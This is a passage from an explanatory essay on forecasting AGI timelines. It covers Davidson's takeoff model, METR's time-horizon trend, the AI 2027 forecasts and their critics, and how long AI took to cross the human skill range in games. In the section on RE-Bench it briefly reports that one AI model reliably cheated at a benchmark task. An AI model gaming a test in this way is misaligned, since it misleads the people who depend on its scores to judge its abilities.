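The training requirement and the limits of current AI give only an upper bound on the gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and the required 10³⁶ FLOP. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gap could be at most 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson thought that a run 300 times larger would still fall short of 20% of tasks, which lowers the bound to about nine. He used revenue as a check. If AI could have added $500 billion a year to the economy in 2022, it could do about 1% of the world's paid work. AI revenue had been doubling about every two years, and the largest training runs grew tenfold over each doubling. Going from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, so it would take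 about four more orders of magnitude of compute, bringing the total to roughly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Cotra uses "horizon length" to mean how much experience a model must process before it is clear whether a change has improved it. The term is unrelated to METR's time horizon. If 20% of tasks have a horizon length of ten seconds and the hardest have a horizon length of a month, training for the hardest takes about five orders of magnitude more compute than training for that 20%. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he doubted that horizon length was a useful concept.

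To estimate how much domains differ, he used an extrapolation of GPT models' scores on language benchmarks. It implied that the models would master the easiest benchmark with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than the hardest. He lowered this to three because training methods had become more efficient, then added two because jobs vary more than benchmarks do. He also compared GPT-1 with AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, which was about the same size but took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train.

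Davidson judged by feel that, within the single domain of language, two more improvements as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. That implies about five orders of magnitude more training compute, or four with better training methods. The estimate for Go is smaller, at one to three orders of magnitude. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 rating points below the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute gained AlphaGo 300 to 700 points, so covering that gap would take four to nine doublings.

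Evidence from brains suggests an even smaller gap. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and perhaps three times as efficient, which suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude if a chimpanzee could not do 20% of tasks. If a rat bred for the purpose could do them, the gap would be four to six orders of magnitude. Among people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 such steps, or roughly 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. This estimate extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes, and Davidson called it a heroic extrapolation.

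Handing part of a job to AI is often hard, because the job's tasks depend on one another and somebody has to reorganise the work. If AI can take over useful parts of jobs only once it can do nearly the whole job, 20% automation will come shortly before 100%.

If horizon length is counted as 5 orders of magnitude and human brains as 2.5, the weighted average of the five numerical guesses is about 4.2, close to Davidson's figure of four. But the evidence from AI alone averages five orders of magnitude, while the evidence from brains alone averages 2.7. At tenfold growth a year, takeoff would last five years based on the AI evidence and less than three based on the brain evidence.

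One of the report's reviewers, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, objected to both the selection and the averaging. The gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI, so progress within one game is the wrong kind of evidence. AI surpassed the best human Go players when it still could not begin to do many ordinary jobs. The reviewer also pointed out that several of the figures are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two and another shows that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five, not the average of three and a half.

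This is a strong criticism, and Davidson had partly conceded it by noting that comparisons between brains ignore AI's uneven abilities. A person with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply seven-digit numbers, for example, but a calculator can. On this evidence, the gap is probably wider than four orders of magnitude, unless the difficulty of automating parts of jobs narrows it a lot. Davidson did not estimate the size of that effect.

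### How long the gap takes to cross

If effective compute grows tenfold every year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross and a hundredfold gap takes two. Slower growth lengthens both times by the same factor.

| Growth in effective compute | Hundredfold gap | 10,000-fold gap | 100-million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year (Cotra's later rate) | 8 years | 15 years | 31 years |
| 2.3-fold a year (Cotra's initial rate) | 6 years | 11 years | 22 years |
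| 3.2-fold a year (Davidson's average, without AI's help) | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| Tenfold a year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

Davidson's average is only a rough guide for small gaps. He expected companies to begin by devoting a rapidly growing share of the world's chips to their largest training run. That alone could increase training compute tenfold, so he thought a hundredfold gap might take only two or three years to cross.

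He reached his median of about three years by revising the simple eight-year estimate several times. A more detailed simulation of investment, which included bottlenecks that the simple calculation ignored, gave twelve years. Adding AI automation of research and other work to the simulation cut this to five.

A rough calculation shows why feedback has an effect of that size. Suppose the share of tasks that AI has automated, *x*, rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap, and progress runs at 1/(1 − *x*) times its unaided speed. Each stretch of the gap then takes (1 − *x*) times as long as it would without AI. This factor falls evenly from 0.8 to 0, averaging 0.4, so the crossing takes 40% of the unaided time, or about five years instead of twelve.

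The remaining two years came from uncertainty about the inputs. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn values and redrew any that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. A low training requirement also rules out a large gap. Together these constraints reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work reduced the median takeoff to three years.

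A tenth of the simulations came out below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5 years. The three-year median is for tasks in the whole economy. For tasks in hardware and software research alone, the median time from 20% to 100% was 4.3 years. It is longer because the period starts earlier, when AI has had less chance to speed up its own development.

### *GATE* and the wider economy

Davidson admitted that his assumptions about investment were crude. In his model, spending accelerates after the "wake-up" without anyone deciding whether a larger training run is worth the money. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead models investment as a choice about how to divide the economy's output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chips and research, based on what will pay off over time. Adjustment costs make sudden shifts expensive. As AI takes over more tasks, output grows and pays for more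 compute, which lets AI take over still more.

*GATE*, by Epoch AI, keeps the brain-based threshold and the gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks from Davidson's model. With its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Because the two models share a threshold, agreement between them is weak evidence that the threshold is right. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Epoch AI nor Davidson claims to describe well what happens after AI has fully automated research.

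### One scale for every task

All of these models place every AI system on a single scale, as Scott Alexander explains in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and treat more effective compute as more intelligence. But a language model and a game-playing system trained with the same compute can do quite different things, and some tasks may need data that nobody has collected. Davidson answers that a wide gap allows for uneven abilities. This accounts for tasks that take more compute to learn, but not for tasks that systems still couldn't learn with more compute. He listed the model's omission of data as one of its limitations.

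The reviewer also quantified a flaw that Epoch AI later conceded: effective compute misses improvements that help more at some scales of training than at others. The review cites measurements in which the advantage of transformers, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew with the amount of compute. If that pattern held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, a fixed software multiplier would understate that one improvement about 150-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm worth a factor of two at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. If many improvements behave like this, measurements on small models overstate the remaining distance.

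A new technique might also take AI across much of the gap at once. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if a new prompting method or design did this within a few years. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year accordingly.

### Results that look wrong

With the training requirement held at 10³⁶ FLOP, a smaller gap makes AGI arrive later in Davidson's model because it moves the 20% point closer to the end, so AI starts to help with research later. Davidson regarded this as a trade-off in which a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, but that holds only if whatever slows takeoff changes nothing else. If takeoff is slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, AI will also help less with research, and AGI may come later too.

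The interpolation produces another odd result. Suppose a forecaster decides the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged. The formula stretches the whole scale, so the easiest 5% of tasks now need only about a twelfth as much compute as before, and investors "wake up" about two and a half years earlier. The forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks, so the early dates in the model should not move that much, although one could argue that if the hard tasks are spread out, the easy ones probably are too.

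### Kannegieter's case for later dates

In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop but gave five reasons to expect it to run more slowly.

The first was a possible shortage of good training data. AI-written text is filling the web and may degrade the models trained on it, copyright lawsuits could prevent developers from training on many books, and by one estimate high-quality text would run out by 2026. Davidson agreed that data limits pointed toward slower progress, but thought AI-generated data might turn out better than random web text. By late 2025 both compute and algorithms had improved faster than he had assumed, so any shortage had not yet slowed progress below his forecast.

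Kannegieter also argued that more compute would not give the models of 2020 common sense or abstract reasoning, and that AI would remain an aid to workers until researchers made new breakthroughs. Davidson replied that these abilities might come with scale, though new algorithms might be necessary. Kannegieter's argument has held up poorly, since AI companies now leave much of their coding to AI. Any breakthroughs this required came quickly.

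Kannegieter thought automation would raise economic output by less than the model assumes, leaving less money for research. Davidson conceded that his growth assumptions were unrealistic, but thought the share of output going into AI mattered much more than total output.

The largest delay came from the model's parallelization penalty, which represents the effort researchers waste when many work at once. Kannegieter's preferred value moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter found a shift of only two or three years under other settings. Others objected that an AI assistant who doubles each researcher's speed does not increase the number of researchers, and Davidson noted that extra copies of an AI, unlike extra recruits, are as good as the first. Kokotajlo added that rivalry, secrecy and ill-informed investors are also common in other fields of research. The penalty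 may still be too small, but a value taken from human teams probably overstates it for AI.

Kannegieter's last reason was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would cause a delay of about 20 months. A commenter replied that this risk would shrink as the United States built its own factories. Both may be right, since the length of the delay would depend on when China invaded.

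### How faster growth moved the dates

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Davidson's model originally gave AGI in about 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that when forecasters enter the compute growth and algorithmic progress observed since it was published, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The date is sensitive to the assumed growth rate of effective compute. The largest training run of mid-2022 was about 11.5 orders of magnitude short of 10³⁶ FLOP. At Cotra's initial rate of 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes 32 years, until 2054. She assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Substituting that estimate for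 hers, and changing nothing else, doubles the total rate to 0.72 and moves the date to 2038. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the date is 2034.

MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, found a much larger fall for models released between 2023 and 2025. The training compute needed to match an ability that AI already has fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Progress at the frontier could be slower, so forecasters can't simply use that figure in these forecasting models.

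In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged Cotra's premises impressively correct but her conclusion twenty years too late. He had earlier suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the result matches prevailing opinion, and Davidson's model has more than sixty inputs to adjust. He was less suspicious of the takeoff estimate because there was no prevailing opinion for it to match. As a partial check, the reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and seeing how well it predicts the following ten years.

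Even a successful check of that kind would test only the growth rates, not the threshold. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute needed for AGI is the hard part, and that Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but replaced her brain-based estimate with his own. The choice of estimate has a large effect on the forecast. When Davidson reran his simulations with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP and his original growth assumptions, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

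## Forecasts based on the length of coding tasks

By 2025 AI could do enough programming for forecasters to extrapolate that ability directly, without first estimating how much compute it would take to match the human brain. They needed a measure that would keep rising as AI improved. Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, so they level off even if AI keeps improving. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has no maximum because people can always set longer tasks.

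### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks came from HCAST, a varied set of problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench, a small set of research engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours each. METR added 66 short tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. It hired skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Where it had no reliable timings, it used experts' estimates.

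METR runs each AI model several times on every task, about eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's 50% horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of roughly 0.86.

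A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

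The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That error is tolerable for forecasting, since a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a 4.5-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a more damaging error. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the recorded times understate the length of those tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

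### The trend since 2019

METR originally estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. The revision made recent progress look faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth in time horizons since 2024 at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with 3.3-fold under the old estimate. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of companies' compute.

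Progress had not slowed by November 2026, when METR published its next large update. The doubling time was still about 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. Cautious extrapolation had underestimated this progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

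These late figures are much less reliable than the early ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised task set as "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model completes nearly every task, its fitted curve falls to 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and a few failures determine where. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a task set that includes much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR can still place the newest models on the scale, but the human times are now mostly estimates, so the scale depends partly on judgement.

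### The inputs to the AI 2027 forecast

The first method in Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast extends this trend to the level of a superhuman coder. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose 80% because they judged that an AI replacing a company's programmers would have to be about that reliable, and because METR reported horizons at that success rate.

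The forecasters estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They drew on METR's long-run and recent trends and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, where the time horizon had doubled every 2.5 months since late 2023. They considered the longest trend the most robust, but the latest trends were faster. According to METR's later figures, the doubling time was slightly shorter than 4.5 months.

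The thresholds involved much more guesswork. Lifland estimated that an AI that could fairly consistently do real work tasks lasting six months should be able to automate large coding projects. He then raised the figure twentyfold, to ten years, to convert it to METR's scale. METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, and Lifland thought poor feedback was probably the most important. The people METR timed were also slower than a company's own engineers would be. On problems taken from METR's own code, they needed 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff, who already knew the code. Lifland's range extended to 1,200 years because he thought the mismatch might be far larger than twentyfold.

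Jurkovic, who worked at METR, made no such conversion. By METR's method, the people it timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks by the time its own horizon reached that length. Jurkovic expected AI with a one-month horizon to automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. The central estimate is 1.5 months, with a lower bound of 16 hours and an upper bound of two working years.

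METR itself used a threshold of one month for a different milestone, AI that would transform the economy. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes METR's two reasons: an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to work could write large applications and make scientific discoveries, and a new employee takes about a month to become useful. Each of these thresholds depends on an idea of what a job consists of, which cannot be derived from the trend.

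### From 15 minutes to ten years

Ten working years are 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times 15 minutes. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years therefore takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total for *n* doublings is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1, or 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), months. For 16.3 doublings, that is about 37 months, half the constant-rate figure. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are needed. Any threshold, even a million years, would therefore be reached before the end of 2028.

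The forecasters also allowed for slowing growth, with each doubling taking 10% longer than the last. The table gives the time from March 2025 to reach their central thresholds and both ends of Lifland's range.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Lifland, low) | 9.3 | 28 months | 42 months | 64 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
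| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 years (Lifland, high) | 23.2 | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

If growth in task length accelerates, raising the threshold from one month to 1,200 years delays the forecast date by only 13 months. If growth slows, the delay is 25 years. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure of the threshold and still give a narrow range of dates, but only if they are confident that growth will accelerate.

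In the published model, Lifland assigned a 45% probability each to accelerating and constant growth and 10% to slowing growth, while Jurkovic assigned 40%, 50% and 10%. Their simulations added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to qualify as a superhuman coder, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. The simulations also let AI speed up research along the way. Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than any date in his row of the table.

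Part of that speed came from a mistake. The forecasters meant to increase AI's contribution gradually. For example, halfway to a superhuman coder, research might run at 1.9 times its unaided speed. In December 2025 they disclosed that their code would have given 3.1 times in the same example. They estimated that the mistake shifted the median by about nine months.

### The second method: a benchmark and seven gaps

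Lifland gave more weight to the other method, which starts from RE-Bench. He preferred to estimate each difference between benchmark tasks and real work separately, instead of leaving them implicit in a threshold.

The forecasters used five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI scored about 0.6. The forecasters set the finishing point at 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. They fitted a logistic curve to past records, and the curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

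An AI at that level would still be unable to do much of what a company's engineers can do. The forecasters listed the missing abilities, arranged them as milestones of increasing difficulty, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate each would take. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates.

| Ability still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
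| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The forecasters had good data for two of the seven rows, the length of tasks and the fall in costs, and estimated the rest much less rigorously. For the feedback row, Jurkovic looked at how far AI's success on METR's messier tasks lagged behind its success on the tidier ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks under an hour and seven months for longer ones. FutureSearch's figure is six times Jurkovic's, partly because of how AI agents behaved on RE-Bench. The agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts, and real research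 often has no score to check.

The medians were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's two methods agreed within about 16 months, but they are not independent. Month-long tasks are the largest item in Lifland's and Jurkovic's columns, and both forecasters estimated that row from the same time-horizon trend that the first method uses. Where the second method departs from the trend, it replaces one large guess with several smaller ones. The smaller guesses are no better informed, but they make disagreements easier to locate, as the feedback row shows.

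### The argument for accelerating growth

The argument for superexponential growth starts from a hypothetical AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length. No task is too long for it, so its horizon seems to be infinite. A constant doubling time never produces an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the doubling time must at some point get shorter.

The AI Futures Project added a reason to expect this to begin early. People carry out long projects by dividing them into stages, tracking progress and changing the plan when something fails. Once an AI has learned those skills, longer projects require few new ones. Going from one-second to one-day projects should therefore take more learning than going from one-year to 100,000-year projects, even though the length increases by about the same factor in both cases.

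The first half of the argument depends on the definition of a horizon. METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds at a task, regardless of how well a person would do. An AI that outperforms everyone may still fail more often as tasks get longer, as people do, in which case its horizon stays finite. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded this in a footnote. They replied that horizons could still become extremely long, but granted that this has little bearing on growth over the range they were forecasting.

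The idea of an infinite horizon can be saved by defining the horizon as the task length at which AI falls behind people. If the AI is ahead on short tasks and its success rate falls no faster with length than the human rate does, it never falls behind. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the slope for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, had basically caught up with that of METR's human testers. This did not have the consequences that the argument needs, since companies still employed software engineers. The testers are a weak standard because they tended to give up on long artificial tasks that they had little reason to finish, so an AI could have an infinite lead over them and still be unable to run a research project.

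### Testing the curve

The data available in early 2025 could not distinguish accelerating growth in time horizons from growth at a constant rate. Extended backward from its 4.5-month doubling time, the accelerating curve gives about 9.1 doublings over the previous six years. METR's constant doubling time of 7.5 months for the 80% horizon gives 9.6. The difference of half a doubling is well within the uncertainty in the horizons.

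METR found that an exponential fitted its first data much better than a hyperbola, which, like the AI 2027 curve, reaches infinity on a fixed date. This result is evidence against only steep acceleration, because each doubling takes half as long as the last in a simple hyperbola but nine-tenths as long in the AI 2027 curve.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) more directly addresses the premise that later doublings are easier, because it reanalyzes the tasks themselves. It used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans take to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of the time, so each doubling added about the same difficulty. This supports constant growth over the task lengths METR had tested, but doublings could still be easier among tasks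 that take months.

The forecast's starting point, 15 minutes, lies inside the flat stretch, so the first doubling, to 30 minutes, should have been unusually easy. The best models passed through these lengths in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the flat stretch may have exaggerated the acceleration that forecasters noticed at the time. It can't fully explain that acceleration, because horizons have since grown from hours to about a week at a similar pace.

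Another test is how models have performed since the forecast. In August 2025, tdko pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the superexponential line on an AI 2027 graph would reach four hours by the end of that year. tdko took this as strong evidence against the superexponential model. The line was indeed too steep, since even Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, would have had an 80% horizon of only about 2.4 hours if the usual ratio of five held.

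The gentler curve in the worked example does better. Twenty months after March 2025, the predicted 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours if the doubling time stays constant and about 12 hours if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a working week converts to roughly eight hours at 80%, which falls between the two predictions. The predictions differ by a factor of 2.2, slightly less than the possible error that ErnestScribbler found in the horizons. After a year and a half of new models, nobody can tell from METR's data which curve is right, although the two curves imply dates three years apart for Lifland's threshold.

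### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of both methods. A central complaint was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of where AI stands today. If the best model of March 2025 had managed tasks of 15 microseconds instead of 15 minutes, AI would have needed 26 more doublings to reach ten-year tasks than it does from 15 minutes, but would have reached them less than eight months later. titotal also thought the arguments for the curve were too weak to justify relying on it so heavily, and warned people against basing life decisions on such a model.

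Lifland replied to the complaint about starting points that the probability of acceleration depends on the horizon, so somebody who starts the model at a much shorter horizon should also think acceleration less likely there. In May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson, he had already replaced the fixed probability with one that rises as horizons lengthen, which made the first method's median five months later. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research added another 13 months. Altogether, the May changes moved that median from August 2027 to February 2029.

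The authors kept their approach in response to the wider complaint but described it more modestly. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer acknowledging that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They regard this as unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

The changes fix the absurd result, but they also confirm titotal's more important point that the model was never as informative as its simulations made it look, since its median moved by a year and a half after one round of comments. The forecasters are right that refusing to model the question would still require judgement. However, they chose the probability of acceleration themselves, and the worked example shows that this number can halve the predicted wait.

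### A sigmoid through the same data

Growth could also slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off, to METR's figures for 15 leading models. Their curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate growth had already begun to slow when they published in February 2026.

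A sigmoid is steepest at half its maximum. The best models in mid-2025 had 50% horizons of just under two hours, so a sigmoid that is steepest in June 2025 should level off below four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

Much of the forecast's inaccuracy comes from the fitting method. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised it in the horizon's logarithm. On the raw scale, a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. The few newest models therefore dominate the fit, and the years of steady doubling before them have almost no effect. The sigmoid's error on the raw scale was about a twelfth of the exponential's, but only the sigmoid had been fitted on that scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair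 and that they had no data left to test the curves.

Their second model has a better rationale. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language models and one for reasoning, meaning newer models' ability to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each technology improves rapidly and then levels off. If a new technology arrives as the last one levels off, the product of their sigmoids can look exponential for years, but it stops growing when no new technology arrives. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning. This model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

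Later results have also contradicted the slowdown dates given by Ge and colleagues. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, it would have reached about seven hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had passed that in February. By November the horizon was about a week and the doubling time had not lengthened. Ge and colleagues said that their goal was to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and the failure of their dates does not refute their explanation of how an exponential might end. METR objects that, before a slowdown appears in the data, small changes in the early points produce wildly different ceilings. This objection applies to any attempt to date the end in this way.

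### Benchmark tasks as a sample of research work

A forecaster who applies METR's time horizon to an AI company treats METR's tasks as a sample of the company's work, but the sample isn't random. METR designed the tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can usually score the results. Engineers at a company rely on knowledge of the project, deal with other people and often have to decide what counts as success. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the code.

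AI does worse when tasks resemble ordinary work. METR found this for the messier tasks in its original paper, and later found that AI agents perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In November 2026, METR had models design evaluations that it might use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none good enough to use, but that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard, which every model had clearly missed a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

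A forecast can still be accurate if its tasks are a poor sample of real work. If AI's horizon on real work were always a fixed fraction of its horizon on METR's tasks, both would double at the same rate, and the forecaster would only have to raise the threshold. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were at very different levels. Lifland assumes a fraction of one-twentieth when converting six months to ten years.

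That guess can now be compared with estimates in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam also estimated the same models' horizons on METR's scale, using a composite of benchmark scores, and these were 33 and 41 times as long. Those ratios are close to the factor of 20 that Lifland had allowed for, since the difference is at most about one doubling, or less than five months. Jurkovic's forecast had made no such allowance, and a factor of 33 to 41 would add about two years to it at a 4.5-month doubling time.

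But the gap may not be constant. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend. A plausible reason is that companies can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks whose results a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that harder-to-check tasks may not have shared in the speed-up since 2024. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the gap is widening, the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong rate for the forecast, and adjusting the threshold would not correct the error.

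A forecaster could instead start from the 16-minute horizon on real work. Reaching Lifland's real-work threshold of six months, or about 1,000 hours, would take roughly 12 doublings. These would finish in the middle of 2030 at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or in late 2033 at the older pace of seven months. Both dates are later than many forecasters now expect, and the six-month threshold may be the reason. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, even though its horizon on real work there is only minutes. Engineers divide up the work, check the results and rerun failed tasks, so the horizon at which a company could do without them may be a poor measure of how much of their work AI takes over before then.

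## Progress through the human skill range in games and other fields

Coding is only part of research, and nobody has measured AI's research taste for long enough to extrapolate a trend. Forecasters have therefore asked how long AI took in other fields to cross the human skill range, from ordinary practitioners to the best.

Suppose a company's AI becomes as good at choosing experiments as its average researcher. If AI usually crosses the human skill range in a year, the company will soon have AI that chooses better than anyone on its staff, and little time to prepare. If it usually takes decades, people will keep directing the research long after AI becomes useful at it.

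### How long earlier crossings took

The research group AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long AI took to cross the human skill range in several fields. AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play in English draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for chess, where programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all.

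Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human players. The end date is fairly firm, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and a new version that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. The start date is much less certain, because early Go programs did not enter human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace relied on informed guesses that they had passed beginners by 1987. The first program dates from 1968, so the crossing could have taken as long as 49 years.

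AI crossed the human range faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that a program must sort into categories, with five guesses per photograph. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and then three more to match a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that automated systems for diagnosing this eye disease from images started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

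| Field | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
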